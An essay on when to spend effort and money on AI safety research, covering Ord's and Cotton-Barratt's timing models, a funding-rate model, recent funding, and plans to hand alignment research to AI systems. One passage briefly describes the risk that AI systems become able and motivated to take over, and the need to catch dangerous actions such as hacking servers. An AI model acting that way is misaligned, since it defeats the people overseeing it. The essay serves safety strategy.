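A researcher in 2015 could choose a direction that stayed useful after the technology changed, even though the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not yet exist. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) probably lasted because it assumes little about how a system works and needs only behaviour that people can judge. Its reliance on human judgement is also its main weakness, since people can mistake bad behaviour for good.

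Christiano's account supports Ord in other ways. Ord discounts early research partly because somebody else might have done it anyway, and Christiano thinks RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He also expects people to do most of the effective safety work on systems much closer to posing a risk. Many of the benefits he claims for the early work are of the kind Ord makes exceptions for. He says it gave researchers practical experience, helped them learn which problems were fundamental, and made it easier to persuade others to work on the harder ones.

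RLHF's wide use does not prove that it reduced the danger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano answered that the chat format and easy public access mattered more, and that people would soon have noticed how good language models had become anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. But if others would soon have developed RLHF, its developers deserve less credit for its benefits as well as less blame for its harms.

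In 2017, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and would not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", though he did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to keep their main efforts on it, partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left.

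This looks like a clear case of nearsightedness, because gradient descent later produced the leading AI systems. But a group that began the same slow work in 2022 would have had even less time to finish it, so the failure is also a reason to start such work early or not at all. MIRI kept most of the research private by default, which makes it harder for later researchers to learn from the failure. When the plans changed, some staff left because the old work had suited them better. Trained people are less flexible than money, so Ord's argument for building up resources early applies less well to specialists.

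Opinions differ on the value of Agent Foundations, a MIRI programme that began in 2013 and studies mathematically what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. The team left MIRI in 2024 because Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, however, a MIRI employee called the programme "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Both judgements could be correct, since a theory can influence how researchers think long before it helps anyone control an AI system.

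Early research may have helped MIRI most by changing its purpose. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI began in 2000 as an attempt to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky first looked into the alignment problem, he concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment instead, which was course setting in Ord's sense.

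We cannot tell from these cases whether early research is worth a tenth as much as late research or half as much. RLHF is famous because it succeeded, and outsiders know about MIRI's failure because MIRI announced it. A fair test would require listing all the safety projects from before 2018 and estimating what each contributed. Even two projects chosen at random, one useful and one not, would be weak evidence. The chance of exactly one success in two is 18% if one early project in ten is useful and 50% if half are, so this result would favour the optimistic view by less than three to one. It is also too early to know whether any of this work will help people control AI systems much more capable than today's.

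### The question the EA Forum asked in 2026

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the Effective Altruism Forum, chose Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written 12 years earlier. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, provided much of the early funding for AI safety. Tremlett asked whether the movement had divided its resources correctly over the past decade and ran a poll on whether it should have invested more in community growth and less in research.

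Three people explained their answers. The user Mjreard called the past decade "a pretty marked success", but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems require. He thought other projects had several times drawn people and money away from efforts that were growing well. Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth copying the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre based her answer largely on her belief that people who expect AI risk soon have too much influence on the discussion. If she is right, growth has more time to produce results.

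Three comments are very little evidence, and the question concerned the whole movement, not just AI safety. Even a clear answer about the past wouldn't settle what to do now. A student who joined the field in 2016 has had ten years to become an expert, while one who joins in 2026 may have one or two if AI arrives soon. So someone could wish the movement had recruited more in 2016 and still think most of the effort should now go into research.

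### How fast growth can change a field

Ord also warned against building a movement as fast as possible, because rapid growth could lower the quality of its discussions, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. One has to weigh these risks against the benefit of having more people sooner.

The faster a field grows, the fewer experienced members it has to teach each newcomer. If a field doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, seven in eight members joined in the past three years, so each more experienced member has seven newcomers to teach. At 17% growth a year, only 38% of members joined in the past three years, so experienced members outnumber newcomers. In a field that doubles every year, new members will learn mostly from each other, or do whatever employers and funders reward. The problem is worse if the experienced members followed Ord's advice and spent their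 early years recruiting, because they have less research experience to pass on.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update argued that movements that grow by seeking converts usually drift far from their original mission and pick up the irrational habits of the society around them. The commenter cited religious and political history but gave no specific example. A research field has some protection that a religion or political party may lack, since experiments can show that a popular idea is wrong.

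It can also be hard to tell whether a change in values is a loss. MIRI's leaders think most of the field works on topics that miss the central difficulties of alignment or assume them away. By their standard, the field has already moved away from the problems that matter most as it has grown. Christiano thinks researchers should solve real problems one at a time, and that the safety community takes some weak theoretical arguments too seriously. If he is right, newcomers with engineering experience may have improved the field, and slower growth would have delayed that improvement.

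## The case for doing direct research early

Recruiting and fundraising take years to produce results. If AI arrives before then, only people already doing safety research will have been able to prepare for it. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepts most of what Ord says about timing, but thinks this possibility justifies more early direct research than Ord's advice suggests.

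Suppose 100 people work on AI safety today and the field grows by 5% a year. If AI arrives in five years, the field will have done about 550 researcher-years of work. If it arrives in 50 years, the field will have done about 21,000. An extra researcher-year today is therefore almost 40 times as large a share of the total in the five-year case as in the 50-year case. Early arrival may be less likely, but far fewer people would be preparing for it.

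Doing a larger share of the work is more valuable only if additional effort brings diminishing returns, so the argument depends on how the chance of success rises with effort.

### Why success may rise with the logarithm of effort

In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt treats a hard research problem as yielding nothing until people have put in a threshold amount of work, at which point they solve it. We can estimate that threshold fairly well for a task like giving every child a laptop, but nobody knows it even to within a factor of ten for building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. He counts a problem as this uncertain if we should give no range from X to 10X more than about a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

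The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to give every tenfold range the same probability. Suppose AI safety needs somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. That span contains four tenfold steps, so each gets 25%. If a is the lowest plausible amount of work, b the highest, and x the total that people do before the deadline, then

chance of success = ln(x / a) / ln(b / a)

With 1,000 researcher-years of work, the field has covered two of the four steps and has a 50% chance of success. Another 9,000 researcher-years would raise that chance to 75%, but going from 100 to 1,000 also added 25 percentage points and took a tenth as much work. Each doubling of total researcher-years adds 7.5 points.

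The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve:

added chance = 1 / (x × ln(b / a))

Here ln(b / a) is about 9.2, so an extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100 and about 0.011 when it is 1,000. The gain is inversely proportional to the total.

Cotton-Barratt argues that each doubling of the total effort put into a whole field should bring roughly the same benefit, if the field's problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and researchers solve the easier ones first. A field whose resources grow exponentially would then progress at a steady pace.

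The curve can be wrong in several ways. If the solution includes 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, the first 999 cannot solve the problem, however easy the rest is. The essay *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies the same curve to problems where partial solutions are worthless, and notes that each contribution is smaller when uncertainty is wider. If the plausible range of difficulty covered eight orders of magnitude instead of four, an extra researcher-year would add half as much.

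The curve also ignores serial depth, meaning how many research steps must be done in sequence. This matters most for early arrival, where the formula gives the highest value for an extra researcher's contribution but there may be too little time to complete those steps.

### The direct-value model

Cotton-Barratt compares safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 with work aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work on either is the chance that people will face that version of the problem, times the chance that the work makes the difference. By the logarithmic rule, the second chance is proportional to the relevance of today's work divided by the total work the problem will receive. So

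value of early-arrival work / value of late-arrival work = (p early / p late) × (n early / n late) × (r late / r early)

where p is the probability of arrival in that period, n is the relevance of work done now, and r is the total work done before the deadline. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate these ratios, along with a fourth ratio, h late / h early, that he uses in a separate model of growth.

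| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p early / p late | Probability of arrival in each period | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n early / n late | Relevance of today's work to each problem | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r late / r early | Total work each problem will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h late / h early | Work already done on each problem | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

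The median of 0.22 means that his colleagues thought late arrival four or five times as likely. The 1.5 reflects nearsightedness, since people can guess better what will help with AI that is close. The 10 means that late-arriving AI would get ten times as much safety work, so each researcher-year spent on it would add a tenth as much. Together they give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra researcher-year was therefore worth about three times as much when it prepared for the less likely case.

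This compares direct research on early arrival with direct research on late arrival, so it does not refute Ord. If recruiting people to prepare for late arrival does four times as much good as direct research on it, recruiting is still the better choice.

### The growth model

The direct-value model assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes the opposite, that existing work on a problem leads to more work and that the total grows exponentially. If someone adds 1% to that total, it stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been.

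Under logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same chance of success whether the deadline is in 10 years or 60. The late problem therefore loses its handicap of being crowded. What matters instead is how large a percentage a researcher-year adds today. If people have done 100 researcher-years on early arrival and 300 on late arrival, one more adds 1% to the early total but only a third of 1% to the late one. The ratio is

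(p early / p late) × (h late / h early) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

so late-arrival work is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt thinks this model favours late arrival too strongly, because growth usually levels off. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

### How easily the answer changes

The estimates behind the medians vary widely. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. Changing a single number can reverse either model's result. In the direct-value model, using 1.4 instead of 10 for total work lowers the result from 3.3 to 0.46, which favors late arrival. In the growth model, replacing 3 with 6.5 raises the result from 0.66 to 1.4, which favors early arrival. Cotton-Barratt's firmest conclusion is only that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude.

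He also warns that logarithmic returns do much of the work in both models. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which suggests that young fields follow a square-root rule instead. The value of extra work then falls with the square root of the total, so the factor of 10 shrinks to about 3.2 and the direct-value result becomes

0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 = 1.06

which is a tie. AI safety was certainly a young field in 2015.

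The probabilities have since shifted toward early arrival. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years would replace the probability ratio of 0.22 with 1. If nothing else changed, the direct-value model would give 15 and the growth model 3, both in favour of early arrival. Ord's current median of 2038 is fairly close to that view.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect the possibility of AI arriving early anyway, because they hate looking silly. Someone who prepares for a 1% chance will probably seem in hindsight to have wasted 20 years. In the discussion of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, when a reader asked what such work would involve, he suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, developing ways to contain it, or collecting good data on human values, though he said all of these could turn out to be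 useless.

### How fast to spend the money

Cotton-Barratt's models rank small additions of work but do not say how much of a fund to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate this. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and keeps track of three stocks:

- Money earns interest until the funder spends it.
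- Research covers technical knowledge, but also skilled researchers and safe models.
- Influence is the degree of control the funder's community has over how developers build AI.

With the default settings, money and research change each year as follows:

change in money = interest − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

The 3% stands for work that becomes outdated. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years, and becomes harder to gain as others compete for it.

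The exponent of 0.3 makes a last-minute rush very inefficient. With spending measured in millions of dollars, $10 million a year for ten years produces 10 × 10^0.3, or about 20 units of research, ignoring work that becomes outdated. Spending $100 million in a single year produces 100^0.3, or about 4 units. To match the steady spending, the saved money would have to grow more than 200-fold. With an exponent of 0.6, the top of the range Cook considers plausible, growth of less than fivefold would be enough.

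Research and influence together determine preparedness, S, and the chance of a good outcome if AI arrives is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped. A little preparation barely helps, the next amount helps a lot, and beyond that there is not much left to gain. Cotton-Barratt's curve has no slow start, so it never gives a funder a reason to save until she can afford a big push. The S-shaped curve sometimes does.

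The funder wants the highest chance of success, averaged over the years in which AI might arrive and slightly discounted for other catastrophes. Cook and Corlouer use optimal control, a branch of mathematics that finds the best path over time. On the best spending path, the last dollar spent on research adds as much to the chance of success as the last dollar spent on influence or the last dollar saved. Otherwise, the funder could raise the chance of success by moving money from one use to another.

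### What the spending model found

Cook and Corlouer estimated in 2022 that funders were spending at most 3% of their AI risk money each year. The best spending rates in their model were higher in every case. The table shows the average best rate for 2022 to 2030, with a range where their text gives more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Even chance of AI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
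|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The harder the safety problem is, the faster funders should spend if AI is close, and the slower they should spend if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder with decades left can save until she has enough to reach the steep part, but one with eight years has to try right away.

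The benefit of getting the rate right also varies. Compared with a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improved the model's measure of success by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median. With a 2050 median, the gain was about 12% in the easy and medium cases and less than 2% in the hard case.

When Cook later ran the model with uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. These figures come from few samples, but they are a better guide than the 35% in the corner of the table for someone unsure of her timelines.

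In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, shorter timelines also called for faster spending, but the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with AI expected within a decade. One reason is that the model's funder values any money left over after AI arrives safely. In an earlier draft without that assumption, the funder spent a much larger percentage each decade.

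### Spending early is not the same as doing research early

Cook and Corlouer count skilled researchers as part of the research stock, so a grant that trains people counts as research spending. Their results are therefore an argument against Hanson's advice to save money, but not against Ord's advice to build the field first.

A second model in the same work is closer to Ord's question. The funder holds a growing stock of people, skills and trust, and can use some of it each year on direct work that soon loses its value. If the median date for AI's arrival was 2040 or 2050, the best plan used no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first. If it was 2030, the best plan used 5–10%. When a commenter asked about labour, the earlier spending model's author got a more extreme answer. If the field had 1% of the labour it needed, could grow by 20% a year and expected AI around 2050, everyone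 should build capacity until 2050.

Both results assume that people can build capacity without doing much research, which the commenter on Ord's essay doubted. They also depend on long timelines. If AI may be only a few years away, people move into direct work even in these models.

### Serial research and the last-minute alarm

Cook and Corlouer tested what happens if each piece of research makes the next more expensive, as when progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. They also tested the reverse, where early research opens up more topics to work on in parallel. Both changes raised the best spending rate. The result for serial research surprised them, and they left it for later work. Their version of serial research makes progress more expensive but sets no minimum time for it, so a funder with enough money could still complete four years of sequential steps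 in one year.

They got another odd result when they added a fire alarm, a short period in which everyone knows that AI is about to arrive. In the model, expecting this warning led the funder to spend more beforehand rather than save for it. An alarm that let her spend 10% of her money over six months improved the measure of success by 36%, and one that let her spend 20% over a year improved it by 56%.

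Two of Cook's guesses may explain this. During the alarm, doubling the research budget increases output by less than 4%, while having twice as much research from earlier years increases it by 23%. If they are right, money that arrives with the alarm does little unless researchers already have earlier work to build on, so waiting until then to start research would waste much of that money.

But the result is shaky. The economist Philip Trammell found a flaw in this part of the model, which Cook acknowledged without recomputing the results. The value of spending after the alarm depends on the units used for money. The model represents poor returns by lowering an exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. If $100 million is entered as 100 (in millions), this cuts output from 4.0 to 1.3, but if it is entered as 0.1 (in billions), output rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The flaw does not affect the rates in the table,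 because they assume no alarm. Cook also wrote, in the addition on uncertain inputs, that leaving out the alarm would probably raise the best rate, the opposite of the earlier finding.

### The limits of the spending model

Cook says he spent at least five minutes, and "sometimes no more", on each of the model's roughly 40 inputs. He and Corlouer consider the model's treatment of outside research its biggest weakness. If universities and AI companies do most of the safety work, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending cannot delay AI and that more capable AI does not make safety research easier. The method sometimes fails to find the best schedule.

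Another objection is that no single funder controls the money. Each funder has to consider what the others will do and how they will respond to her, which makes the problem a game rather than an optimisation. Suppose three funders agree that together they should spend $300 million this year. If one of them is going to spend $300 million anyway, the other two should save. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied games of this kind between patient and impatient funders. In the simplest versions, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient ones spend nothing later.

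So no single funder could decide what to do from the rate for the whole community alone, even if that rate were correct. Cook called the objection fair, but thought the simplification worked well enough because the funders shared a goal. His reply is less convincing in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the main funders, still lists one funder as by far the biggest, but predicts large donations from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in an AI developer and may have different priorities.

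### How spending has changed since 2022

A plan to save money for later can fail because the money disappears. Cook's starting figure of $4 billion for AI risk, for example, was a share of the wealth of donors linked to effective altruism. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt weeks after the model came out.

The largest remaining funder, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, has greatly increased its spending. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put their wealth at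 $20 billion, so spending a billion dollars in a year would use 5% of it. If one-sixth of the money is for AI risk, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, the rate is about 30% of that share. The true rate depends on how much the couple intend to spend on AI eventually, but either way it is well above the 2022 rate.

Coefficient Giving is in a hurry partly because its president, Emily Oehlsen, now expects transformative AI sooner than she used to. She also expects a wave of new donors, and argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they get today is worth more than money they get in two years.

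Much of the new money may come from Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public in November. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be almost three times Cook's starting fund. But the promise is voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. The prospect gives existing funders a reason to spend now, because their money would make up a smaller share of the total later.

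### Whether effort matters most if AI comes soon

Cotton-Barratt's argument is now a common reason for focusing on short timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its authors call rough, disputes part of it. Leverage here means how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. The note compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

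They agree that early arrival is more neglected and probably more dangerous. But later arrival gives the field time to train people, expand organisations and find better strategies. Progress after automation would probably also be slower, so people might have longer to use AI systems they can control. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good, a factor that Cotton-Barratt's models leave out.

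Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated how good that future would be. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between people with different values. Mia's figures for 2027 and 2035 were

2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21

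2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27

By her estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more if AI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and by Will's it is worth 54% more. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They caution that if they had made their estimates on a different day, 2027 could have come out ahead.

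This correction is small next to the other uncertainties. Applying it to Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 would still give between 2.1 and 2.6 in favour of early arrival, although the periods do not match. Forethought's more useful point is that the answer depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once probably do the most good by preparing for short timelines, because skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders have more leverage around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should perhaps aim at 2045.

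The decision must still account for how likely each arrival date is. Someone who thinks transformative AI is three times as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035 should prepare for 2027, unless her work would do more than three times as much good in the later case. At Coefficient Giving, one team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates.

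## The case for leaving most of the research to AI systems

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models count only research by people. If AI systems later do far more research than people ever could, a researcher-year of human work today will be a tiny share of the total. Cotton-Barratt now makes this point himself. *Which questions can't we punt?*, which he wrote with Rose Hadshar and another colleague, recommends a "just-in-time" approach to AI strategy, in which people work on what they will need to understand before AI help arrives and put off the rest.

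Technical safety researchers proposed this idea earlier. OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in 2022, and an early post, *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, explains why it might work. Although nobody had an alignment method that would scale to much more capable AI, existing methods might be enough to get a vast amount of research out of AI systems before those systems were both able and motivated to take over. People would mainly have to recognise progress on parts of the problem and notice dangerous actions, such as an attempt to hack the servers.

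Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* calls the goal an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), meaning AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. With such a system, people could do at least as well as they would have without it, and much faster.

### What a hundredfold increase would do

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues guess that capacity for strategy research will reach 100 times today's level in about five years. How much this lowers the value of today's work depends on how long people have the extra capacity before they need an answer.

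Suppose ten researchers study a question for five years, for a total of 50 researcher-years. AI then raises capacity overnight to the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total work done by the deadline, so we can find how much AI reduces that value by comparing the totals with and without it.

| Time between the AI help and the deadline | Total without AI | Total with AI | Value that today's work keeps |
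|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 52 | 217 | 24% |
| One year | 60 | 1,050 | 6% |
| Five years | 100 | 5,050 | 2% |

After a hundredfold rise in capacity, today's work loses value gradually, as the AI systems spend more time on the question. If people need the answer two months after the rise, today's work still has about a quarter of its value. Its value falls by orders of magnitude only if the AI systems have a year or more to work on the question. In practice capacity would rise gradually and probably keep rising, and both would lower the figures in the last column. But the table also assumes that AI work is as good as human work and that no step has to wait for another. If either assumption is wrong, the figures should be higher.

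### What can wait and what cannot

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues sort questions in several areas by when somebody will need the answer, so even a very important question can wait.

| Area | What they would postpone | What they would still do now |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Plans for aligning superintelligent AI in a world otherwise like today's | Study misalignment in the next few years' systems, and make those systems safe enough to trust with harder problems |
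| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead on to later ones |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI would make possible | Defences against coups that could happen sooner |
| Space | Agreements on how to divide up galaxies | A limited look at what might happen |
| AI welfare | How exactly companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves | Which decisions will be hard to reverse, and when AI systems might deserve moral concern |

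They also want people to ask which early choices will be hard to undo and which kinds of research to automate first. The answers affect how useful AI help will be later.

Some questions are worth starting on now even though nobody will need the answers for a long time. One of their examples is how beings of vastly different size and intelligence could live together in healthy ways. Answering it might take new theory and many steps that have to be done in order, so a late start could fail even with plenty of AI labour. They also suspect that AI will learn to do research within existing concepts before it can come up with good new ones, which would keep human work on basic concepts useful for longer. One commenter doubted that such work was worthwhile, because it is among the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

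The brief first look they recommend at questions that can wait is a hedge, but it also prepares people to automate the work. As one commenter noted, people who have done some of the work know what good work looks like and can automate it better. Managers have the same advantage when they hire for a job they can do themselves.

Another commenter pointed out that strategy research is almost pure thinking, so it suits AI unusually well. Detecting dangerous pathogens also takes equipment, and building a political coalition takes time. In terms of the start-by rule, AI can shorten the years of research much more easily than the years people need to adopt the results, so the argument for waiting is weaker for safety measures that a government or company has to adopt.

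### How much to discount today's work

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord agreed that AI help is an important reason to postpone some questions, but he thought the essay gave too little weight to the chance that the help will not come in time. The help might all be inside one company that has no interest in those questions. AI might also improve more slowly at the kind of thinking they need, or people might need the answers sooner than they expected.

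He simplified the problem to two possibilities. Either AI does more than 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, or it adds almost nothing. If p is the chance of the first, the expected value of an extra researcher-year today, compared with a future without AI help, is at most about

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.01

If there is a 50% chance of massive AI help, today's work keeps about half its value. At 90% it keeps about 11%, and at 99% about 2%. Ord pointed out that the best topic in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best topic in another. So at a 50% chance of AI help, a researcher with a strong idea about a late-stage question should often stay with it.

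A funder can use the same reasoning to divide a field's effort. She should keep moving researchers between two questions until one more researcher would be equally useful on either. Under logarithmic returns, this happens when the effort on each question is proportional to its importance multiplied by (1 − p). Suppose she has 30 researchers and two questions, and only the second can wait for AI.

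| Chance that AI makes work on the second question redundant | Researchers on the second if both are equally important | Researchers on the second if it is four times as important |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 |

In the first row, the question that can wait still gets half as many researchers as the urgent one, or twice as many if it is four times as important. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues themselves say that later-stage questions often have the highest stakes. So the prospect of AI help should change how much people work on a topic, but it rarely justifies giving it only a quick first look.

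Ord noted that the all-or-nothing assumption might affect the result, and he was not sure how best to relax it. One simple way is to add a middle case. If AI is equally likely to add nothing, to do ten times as much work or to do 100 times as much, today's work keeps (1 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 3, or 37% of its value. Most of that comes from the case where AI adds nothing, so the chance of getting little help matters much more than the exact size of the increase.

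Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but disagreed about how to use it. Work on a question that can wait is useful mainly in futures without timely AI help, so he thought people should ask how much good they could do in those futures. He expected those futures to go worse but was unsure whether that makes extra work there more or less useful. If an extra researcher-year did three times as much good in them, then with a 90% chance of timely help it would keep about 30% of its value instead of 10%. He also suggested trying to make timely help more likely, and Ord agreed.

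They also disagree about how high p can be. Ord thinks it is hard to justify more than 90% for most questions, because people outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools, and an answer may be needed early so that others have time to accept it. Cotton-Barratt thinks 90% is often reasonable. He compares this to predicting, before the industrial revolution, that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. He also expects people to build AI tools for strategy before the most dramatic changes, because the idea is obvious and many will want them.

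The moon example works because more than a century passed between the industrial revolution and the first landing. If the most capable AI arrives a few months after the first AI that is competent at strategy, people may have the capacity but too little time to use it. Cotton-Barratt wants to bet only part of the total effort on help arriving in time. This is fairly close to Ord's position, although the share could differ by a factor of five or more depending on p.

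### How much research AI systems do now

Recent figures from AI companies give some idea of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to help with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, its research division was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time for one AI agent.

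Agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities and which results to pursue.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave estimates of how often agents finish a task with no human help at all.

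| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If a long task were two short ones in a row that could fail independently, agents would complete 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the long tasks. They completed 35%, so either they recover from some of their mistakes or researchers choose more carefully which long tasks to hand over. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better delegation may explain part of the improvement.

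OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people, although they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

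Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a test with outside judges.

This activity matters only if it speeds up research. METR's central estimate was that AI progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast as in the past, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the increase, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. In an earlier study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave only a 20% chance that AI research would become three times as fast by 2029, and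 superforecasters gave 8%.

Two pseudonymous writers on LessWrong are more cautious about METR's result. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits much of the same data with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI help causes the acceleration, OpenAI should show a similar one. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

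That is a fair reason not to treat agent use as progress. But experiments need computing power as well as labour, so their number can stay the same even when agents save researchers a lot of time. If agents also help researchers choose better experiments, researchers can learn more from the same number.

Even if AI becomes much faster, the work people still do will limit the total gain. Suppose people do a share f of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast. If the two cannot overlap, then

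total speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With AI that works 100 times as fast, the results are:

| Share of the work that people still do | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 times |
| 5% | 17 times |
| 1% | 50 times |

A hundredfold speed-up therefore requires people to leave the process almost entirely, including the checking. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. AI systems can still raise capacity by doing 100 times as much work, but then most of it has to go ahead with hardly any human attention.

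### Whether safety research will speed up as much

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are for AI research in general. If AI speeds up safety research less than it speeds up work on more capable models, leaving safety to AI could make the situation worse. Suppose capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, but safety research doesn't until 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace, while safety research would make two years' worth.

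A forecast posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026 predicts which research areas will reach a tenfold speed-up first. The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, using their own ratings and those of three AI models. Scores run from 1 to 10, and a higher score means that AI should help more easily. The table gives the average for each group, and the last column shows how much each factor, once weighted, adds to the lead of capabilities research.

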